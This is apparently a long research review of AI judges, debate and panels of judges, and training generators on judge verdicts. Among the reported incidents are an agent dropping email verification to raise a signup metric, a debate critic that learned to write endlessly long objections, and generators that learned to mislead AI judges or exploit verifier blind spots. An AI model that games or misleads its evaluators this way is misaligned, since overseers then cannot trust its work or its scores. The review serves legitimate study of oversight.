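Tests and outcomes can mislead as well. A test suite checks only what its writers thought of, so it can pass faulty work, as happened with many of the Django patches that Shen and colleagues used. In the signup experiment, the agent once removed the step that verified email addresses. Simulated signups rose, but the model judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, a decision that a real business might well think right. A developer can measure the outcome to see whether the number rose and use a judge to look for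 ways the number might be misleading.

Real outcomes are also slower and noisier than simulated ones. If signups vary from day to day, a rule that accepts only increases will sometimes reject a good change or accept a bad one by chance. Using more visitors or waiting longer reduces these errors, but the agent then gets fewer rounds of feedback.

### When no decisive evidence exists

For some work, the outcome comes too late to use, or nobody can define it precisely. No test can establish, for example, that an essay is insightful. A judge can still compare the essay's factual claims with sources and check that it meets the length limit and answers the question. The rest of the verdict is an opinion, which a researcher can only compare with other people's opinions. Repeated revision is then risky, because the generator may have nothing new to consult and no way to tell whether a change has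 improved the essay.

Replacing the missing users with models only partly solves the problem. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) compared model responses with human ones in an archive of tests by the website Upworthy. The models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect found in people. Calibrating them against human results closed the gap, but that requires some human results.

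A judge can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. Dooskin ran the judge many times on each A/B test and counted only the cases where most of the votes agreed. The judge then gave a verdict on about half of the tests, and its kappa on the significant results rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Some of that rise may have been luck, because Dooskin had tried several thresholds on the same data. In a follow-up on new tests that required a unanimous vote, the judge gave 33 verdicts and got 76% of them right, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 94% of the time.

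## Whether more judges, or judges that argue, add reliability

Dooskin took many votes from one model. A developer can also show the same work to several different judges and follow the majority, or have agents argue about the work before the verdict. Both cost more than a single judge, and both help only if the agents don't all make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for a panel goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two options, one of them right, that each voter picks the right one with probability p, and that their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong gives no clue about the others. If p is above 1/2, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the panel grows. With p = 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with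 25. If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. With p = 0.4, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

A judge can be better than chance overall and still be worse than chance on wrong work. The lenient judge in the earlier worked example accepted 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. A majority of nine independent judges like this would accept 99.9% of correct answers, but also 73% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time, 67% of the answers the panel accepts will be correct, compared with 69% for a single judge.

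Requiring three such judges to all accept an answer can fix this. They will then pass 73% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones, and 84% of the accepted answers will be correct. But they will also reject more than a quarter of the correct answers. This calculation assumes that the judges err independently, which real models do not.

### The effective number of judges

If nine judges always make the same mistakes, their nine votes are worth one. Real panels fall somewhere between this and full independence. To find out where, a researcher records a 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, then calculates the correlation between every two judges' records. The average of these correlations, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For a panel of n judges,

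effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent measurements divides their variance, a measure of random scatter, by n. If every pair has correlation r, averaging divides the variance only by n / (1 + (n − 1)r). This divisor is the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance.

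For nine judges with r = 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here:

| Judges on the panel | Effective number at r = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| Limit | 2.56 |

Reducing the correlation between judges improves reliability more than adding judges does. At r = 0.2, nine judges would be equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, which is more than a panel of any size can reach at r = 0.391.

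### Nine judges from seven model families

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Such questions can be ambiguous. "A woman is walking her dog" implies "a woman is outdoors" to some readers and leaves it open to others. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as the ground truth.

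Kohli used 1,000 items from each of two collections of this kind, MNLI and SNLI, and 1,000 from AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. In a further test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies, and the answers are fixed. The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates on easy, medium and hard items but made its errors independently of the others.

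| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three datasets. But a developer can take a majority vote without the labelled work needed to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the vote was still better there than picking one at random.

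All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Lu and colleagues found that a judge from another family usually filters a generator's answers better, but that does not make several such judges independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the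 same base models. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

Kohli also tried to improve the panel's accuracy by combining the same votes differently. One method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, and another gives more weight to judges that did well on labelled items. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges. A third method, which set the weights from the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. If all nine judges give the same wrong answer, no weighting of their votes can produce the right one.

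For comparison, Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 5.8 independent judges on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The same formula gives correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 for these figures. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred for each item instead of following the same ten people throughout. This removes the effect of any habits that individuals carry from one item to the next. The ground truth was also the majority view of the same hundred people, so a mistake most of them shared would count as the right answer.

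### From ambiguous sentences to code and proofs

Kohli cautions that errors may be less or more correlated in code review than in the language tasks. Some answers counted as errors in those tasks were probably reasonable readings. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67, and RewardBench, which has fixed answers, had the lowest effective number of the four datasets.

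On reasoning problems, *Theoria* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence for judges that work in different ways. It compared a system that checks a solution step by step with two judges that assess the solution as a whole. At least one of the three was wrong on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two. A majority vote would not necessarily get the other 13 right, because two of the three would have to be right on each. With so few errors, the overlap could also be quite different on another set of problems.

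In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), combining judges from one family helped little. With 16 attempts to choose from, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 1.23 percentage points. A model trained to combine nine judges' scores reached 52.3%, compared with 59.3% for the best judge alone, because the weaker judges diluted the best judge's signal.

Panels of judges that look for faults can also reject too much correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* found that small models could catch most errors in proofs with a collection of prompts, each suited to a different way of checking. Some of these prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If a proof fails whenever any prompt finds a fault, the false alarms add up, so the researchers had to search for a second collection of prompts that was better at accepting correct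 proofs.

For software, research reviewed in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* found that combining different models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The gain depended heavily on which models were combined.

Developers can't take a value of r for code or proofs from any of these results. They have to estimate it from the judges' errors on the work in question. In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized after about 200 to 300 labelled items.

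### A panel that beat all its members

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in judges' errors but a better result. It used 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) to check labels on 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages. Each judge decided whether a listing supported a stated value, such as the colour silver, contradicted it or did not settle the matter. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the panel was worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for its best member.

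| Panel | Number of judges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three models, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

Three judges did better when each ran on a different model than when all three ran on the same model with different prompts. This fits the correlation between judges, which was 0.53 when they shared a model and 0.34 when they didn't.

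The two studies are compatible because the effective number does not determine whether a panel beats its best member. When the best judge gets 8 out of 100 items wrong, the panel does better if its majority gets more of those 8 right than it gets wrong among the other 92. The average correlation over all pairs of judges cannot show whether that will happen.

Scarinci and colleagues also built their ground truth in a way that favoured the panel. The software that wrote each listing also labelled it. An expert decided the 1,416 cases where the panel's majority disagreed with that label. The other 89% of listings kept their labels unchecked, so the panel was automatically scored as right on all of them. An expert later audited 400 of these unchecked cases and overturned 12, from which the team estimated that unchecked errors affected about 2% of all the listings. Correcting these errors would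 lower the panel's score to about 93%. It could narrow the panel's lead over the best judge, or reverse it if that judge had been right on nearly all the mislabelled listings, but it could not widen the lead.

The audit included 100 cases where all 21 judges had agreed. The expert overturned none of them, and neither did a second expert who could not see the panel's answers. That result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, well below the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong on MNLI. The task was probably clearer than MNLI, since a listing usually either states a colour or doesn't.

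The whole exercise cost $290.50, about two cents per listing, not counting the experts' time. At that price, a panel may be worthwhile even if most of its votes are redundant.

### Agents that revise after reading each other

Researchers use "debate" for two arrangements. In one, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers, and revise their own. After one or more rounds, the majority answer wins. This is usually a way to produce answers, but a panel of judges can discuss its verdicts the same way.

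To see how much the discussion adds, we have to compare it with a vote that involves no discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, did this with five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They tried two, three and five rounds of debate, and three arrangements for who reads whom. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets:

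| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of the nine forms of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst of the nine forms of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

Voting did better than every form of debate and used less compute. With Qwen, much of the gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. The two were about equal on the other six sets. With Llama, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

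Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an agent gives each possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads other agents' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that chose it. Suppose the right answer has 6 of an agent's 10 units of weight, and the agent reads five answers from agents like itself. On average, three of the five will be right, so the right answer will have 9 units out of 15, which is still 60%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. A particular debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but the average does not change. Voting does improve accuracy, because it turns a small lead for the right answer into a win.

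In this model, agents count the answers they read and do not assess the arguments. Agents that could recognise a good argument would become more accurate over the rounds, but in the experiments the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat. When Choi and colleagues used the ground truth to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. The agents had reached right answers during the discussion but could not reliably tell which answers to keep.

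Later comparisons matched the amount of computation more carefully. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They compared a debate among three agents over three rounds, which produces nine answers, with a vote over nine separate answers from the same model. A single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4%, and voting 84.8%. Debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, because the agents reread each other's answers in every round.

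Ferreira and colleagues also tried 80 teams of three different models. Debate scored 88.4% and a vote among the same models 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers. Giving the agents different personalities lowered their accuracy. The researchers also found that long debates silently overflowed the models' context windows, a fault that may have affected other studies. Fixing it removed a 1.8-point deficit for debate.

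*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate and voting at six token budgets, giving both the same number of tokens each time. The differences ranged from 0.40 points in favour of voting to 0.67 in favour of debate, all within the noise. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

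Reading other agents' answers can also lower accuracy. The worst case for debate in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) was the small model Ministral-3-8B on a set of hard mathematical problems. It scored 24.7% alone and 20.7% after debate. When its agents revised their own answers without seeing each other's, they scored 48.3%, using less than half the tokens.

### Two sides before a weaker judge

In the other kind of debate, two agents argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not find the flaw alone would recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

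Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about little-known scientific and technical developments. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate and chose again. Across all the experiments, 507 people took part. The table shows how often people and some of the AI judges were right:

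| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. When people instead questioned a single agent that argued for one answer, their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

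The contrast in the paper's title is less clear than it sounds. Carro and colleagues had about half of the people start with a false belief about the topic, so people had far more room to improve than most of the models. When the researchers gave models false beliefs in half of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while three other commercial models did not change significantly. People still chose the false statement 42% of the time after the debate.

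In the same study, groups of people who read the debate separately and then voted, with more weight given to confident members, were right 65.3% of the time, the best result for people. Discussion did not make groups of people more accurate than individuals, and it could make AI panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus was not required, a lone dissenter switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time when the dissenter was right and 17.7% of the time when the dissenter was wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference with any method.

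*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to ordinary review. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solver's side. The judges' score was the average of their F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

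Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected about as much correct work as before. On programming problems, adding a second agent to argue for the solution did not produce the same gain, so the benefit did not come from extra computation alone.

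The successful pairings differed from the rest in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only from the solver, but in 31% when a critic also took part. With only five pairings, other differences between the models could explain the pattern. Further rounds of argument added nothing after the critic's opening statement, so a developer could get the same benefit from a single critique at lower cost.

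A judge may also reward the more persuasive side instead of the correct one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one side exploited a bias, such as a preference for longer arguments. Human judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose that side in 2 of 8 cases, but eight cases are too few to show that this method protects a judge. The other human judges chose that side in most cases (119 of 188).

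This matters more if the debaters learn from the judge's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker judge's verdicts to train a model to solve mathematical problems. With a critic arguing against each solution, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. In early trials, however, the critic learned to write ever longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words to stop this.

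## Training the generator on the judge's verdicts

Most judges described so far only sorted finished work, so the generator made the same kinds of mistakes on the next task. A developer can also train the generator on the verdicts, which changes its weights.

Training repeats a cycle in which the generator writes several candidates for one task, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring candidates more likely. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each score with the group's average. If four proofs score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the first proof more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If all four score 1, none of them affects the update. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs only pairs of candidates in which one is marked as better.

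Developers traditionally paid people to provide these scores and preferences. An AI judge can replace some or all of this labelling. When a judge only filters work, its false acceptance rate stays the same as long as the generator and the tasks do. But training on the judge's verdicts pushes the generator towards whatever the judge scores well, including wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones, so the false acceptance rate can rise even though the judge has not changed.

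### Preference data from a generator and a reviewer

Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024) built an early pipeline for producing preference data without human annotators, described in *The Fellowship of the LLMs*. The small model Llama-3.1-8B wrote an answer, Gemma-2-9B suggested improvements, and Llama revised the answer. For each prompt, GPT-4o picked the best of three versions, which was labeled "accepted", and the other two were labeled "rejected". The team used human preferences only to choose the judge. They compared the judgments of six models, alone and in groups, with existing human preferences, and chose GPT-4o because it was consistent and simpler to run than a jury or a debate. Its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.33 to 0.69 on three datasets.

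On 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the answers Llama produced with Gemma as reviewer to Llama's single attempts 71.8% of the time. Most of the benefit seems to have come from revising rather than from using a different model as reviewer. Against GPT-4o's own answers, Llama won 39.2% of comparisons with a single attempt, 47.8% when it reviewed itself and 49.0% when Gemma reviewed it. GPT-4o judged all of these comparisons, including those with its own answers. Arif and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the data, so the figures don't measure what a generator would learn from it.

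### Training the actor and the critic together

A developer can train the critic as well as the generator. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) trains both an "actor" that answers a question and a critic that comments on the answer. The actor then revises its answer, and the conversation runs for five rounds. Before training, the critic was often too agreeable to change the actor's answer.

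The training used questions with known answers. At each point in a conversation, the software produced an ordinary reply, one from a prompt that pointed to the right answer, and one from a prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. It then simulated another round several times from each reply and counted how often the actor answered correctly. If pointing to the right answer raised this rate enough, the software marked that reply as better than the ordinary one. If pointing to a wrong answer lowered it enough, the software marked the ordinary reply as better. It discarded pairs that made little difference. DPO then trained the critic on the remaining pairs, and afterwards trained the actor to work with the new critic. The critic's comments were therefore rated only by whether they led the actor to the right answer.

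Estornell and colleagues tested three small models on five sets of questions. One round of training beat untrained debate in 14 of the 15 combinations, by up to about 8 percentage points. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where accuracy fell from 58% to 51%. The team also paired each trained agent with an untrained partner. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy was:

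| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained debate | 75.1% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Trained critic, untrained actor | 76.9% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| Trained actor, untrained critic | 78.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Both trained | 79.1% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Training the actor alone brought most of the gain. Adding a trained critic to a trained actor changed the average by −0.1 to 1.2 points. Some of the improvement over untrained debate also has little to do with collaboration, because the team trained and tested the agents on different questions from the same sets. On some sets, the trained actor was already more accurate in its first answer, before the critic commented. It is unknown whether the agents would do as well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

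### DeepSeekMath-V2

The software that trained these actors could compare each final answer with a known one. Many proofs have no final answer to compare, and even when a problem has one, a model can reach it by faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a judge, which they call a "verifier", to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. They used its grades to train the generator.

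The process still began with human labels. The team collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.

The verifier learned to read a problem and a proof, list any faults and give a mark. Its reward was higher the closer its mark came to the expert's:

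reward = 1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

This formula ignores the list of faults. Suppose a proof has a gap in its fourth step and the expert gave it 0. A verifier that misses the gap, invents an error in the second step and also gives 0 will earn the full reward. Its feedback would lead the generator to repair a sound step.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts mark the verifier's reports too, and used those marks to train a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's mark. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a report full of invented faults earned little even if its mark was right. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's marks stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained on its scores,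 so the real improvement may be smaller.

The generator started from the verifier's weights and trained on the verifier's marks. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. The verifier's mark for the proof made up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depended on how close the generator's own mark came to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. If that score is 1, the possible rewards for marks of 0 and 1 are:

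| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that fails to prove a theorem gets a higher reward if it admits the failure. But the reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so if the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof full marks, a generator that notices the flaw and reports it gets a reward of 0.76 instead of 1.

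### Replacing the experts' labels

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to mark its proofs. At first, the team had the verifier analyse each proof several times to point the experts to possible faults. They then noticed that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that the meta-verifier could do the checking.

The automatic procedure runs many independent analyses of each proof. When an analysis reports faults, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it. The proof's label is the lowest mark that any analysis gave, provided enough valid analyses gave that mark. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to a human expert or is dropped from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.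 Shao and colleagues report that, in quality checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Repeated analysis works well for faults that the verifier finds only some of the time. If it has a 20% chance of spotting a fault and each attempt is independent, eight analyses will all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 will almost never all miss it. But if the verifier can't recognise a fault at all, every analysis will miss it, the procedure will label the proof correct, and the next verifier will learn from that label.

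### What the trained system achieved

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Human experts marked the best proof for each problem:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
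| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, and part of another |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points |

The best human score in that Putnam competition was 90. The experts' marks matter more than the team's other comparisons, because the verifier marked the proofs in those. The experts' marks also support the verifier's judgment, because the proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses. For the unsolved problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. One model both wrote and judged the proofs, so a generator and judge with the same weights can work well after this kind of training.

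These competitions had only 24 problems in total, too few to establish a low false acceptance rate. The results also don't show how much of the success came from the meta-verifier, the automatic labels or the large amount of computation. Later work has used parts of the method. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof judge that was trained on a meta-verifier's scores and accepts a proof only if eight separate analyses all accept it. The judge clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 at a very high effort setting on proofs that weren't in its training data.

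### Why improvement slows

Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier because a generator that catches up with its judge has little left to learn from it. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) puts this idea into equations for a model that writes several answers, picks the one it judges best, and trains on it. The model's "solver" ability is the quality of its typical answer, and its "verifier" ability is the quality of the answer it picks. Training should help as long as the answers it picks are better than its typical ones.

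The team measured both abilities by the model's uncertainty about the answers, with lower values counting as better. If Uₛ is the solver's uncertainty, Uᵥ the verifier's and G = Uₛ − Uᵥ the gap between them, the model assumes that

dUₛ/dt = −αE and dUᵥ/dt = −βE

Here t is training time, E is a driving force that grows with the gap, and α is larger than β because the solver improves faster. If E grows in a straight line with the gap, E = kG − b, the solution is

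G(t) = G∞ + (G₀ − G∞)e^(−k(α−β)t)

where G₀ is the starting gap and G∞ = b/k is the gap that remains at the end. Both uncertainties level off at the same exponential rate. For example, if the part of the gap that can close halves every two passes through the training data, the first two passes bring half of all the improvement the model will ever get, and the next two bring a quarter. A larger starting gap leads to a better final solver.

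Sun and colleagues trained several small models for ten passes. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%, and exponential curves closely fitted the model's uncertainty (R² above 0.9). This fit doesn't prove that the gap causes the slowdown, since many processes that level off look exponential over ten points. Uncertainty is an imperfect measure of ability because it can fall even when the model's answers are wrong.

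If the gap does drive improvement, better outside answers should raise the models' final accuracy. The team tested this by replacing some of the answers the models had picked with answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3. On the competition problems, final accuracy rose by another 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On easier word problems, where both models already nearly matched DeepSeek-V3, it rose by 0.1 points for Phi-4-mini and fell by 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. It made little difference whether the outside answers were added early, late or evenly throughout training.

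### Over-optimisation

Past some point, training can also make the work worse by the true standard while the judge's scores keep rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this "overoptimization". It can happen even without training, if a developer generates many answers and keeps only the one the judge scores highest.

In an invented example, a generator produces 100 answers, of which 60 are right, 36 are wrong in ordinary ways, and four contain a mistake that the judge cannot detect. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones, and all four with the undetectable mistake. Each round of training makes the generator reproduce the mix of answers that the judge accepted in the round before.

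| Rounds of training | Right answers | Answers with the invisible mistake | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 4.0% | 65.2% |
| 3 | 91.1% | 8.3% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 83.9% | 16.1% | 91.6% |
| 20 | 64.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| 30 | 38.9% | 61.1% | 96.1% |

Training helps a lot at first because it removes ordinary mistakes. After the third round, almost all the remaining wrong answers are ones the judge always accepts, and these slowly replace the right answers. A developer who watches only the acceptance rate will think the generator is improving steadily throughout. The judge's false acceptance rate rises from 28% at the start to almost 100% by the tenth round. If the developer had used the same judge only as a filter, 82.8% of accepted answers would have been right, however long it ran.

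Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in real models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of a stronger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained generators on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored outputs without reasoning first, the generators' scores from them approached the maximum, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. When the judges reasoned first, the reference judge's scores kept rising, but people who read the outputs found that a generator had learned to mislead the AI judges.

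Testing the judges on finished answers did little to predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3.

How far a developer can safely train depends partly on how much the judge has learned from labelled preferences. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

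√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the judge and K measures how far training moves the generator from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More labels raise the limit, but slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 25%, if the formula holds exactly. It fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, although a large model supplied the preferences in place of people.

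### Refreshing the judge

One remedy is to retrain the judge as the generator changes. In Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, the judge compares mathematical solutions with a reference answer. At each step, a simple rule-based program picks out a solution that is almost certainly right, and a language model rewrites it so that it reaches a wrong answer. The judge then trains to score the original above the altered version. The table shows Llama-3.2-1B's average accuracy on five sets of problems:

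| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| Fixed judge | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program alone | 42.2% |
| Refreshed judge | 42.7% |

The fixed judge had scored 89.4% on a standard test of such judges, yet training against it left the generator much worse than before. Refreshing the judge prevented this, but training with a refreshed judge did only half a point better than training with the rule-based program alone. The program also provided the reliable examples for refreshing the judge, so the method needs tasks where a program can check the work at least some of the time.

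For work without such a program, people can label new outputs in each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds of retraining the judge, though the gains shrank. Restarting each round from the original generator was safest, and other starting points often failed to undo early over-optimisation.

### Human labels and exact checkers

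To detect over-optimisation, a developer needs a measure that plays no part in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robots, suggests rescoring the work with a panel of judges that the generator has never trained against, and testing the original judge on cases with known outcomes. A panel of AI judges may share the original judge's blind spots, as the result from Liu and colleagues suggests, so a sample of outputs marked by people is a better test. The sample has to come from the current generator, because human labels on its early work would have missed most of the problem in the invented example.

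Using an exact checker, where one exists, avoids the problem. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, a task where software can work out exactly which reasons matter. When they trained the model on an approximate checker, its score from that checker ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871.

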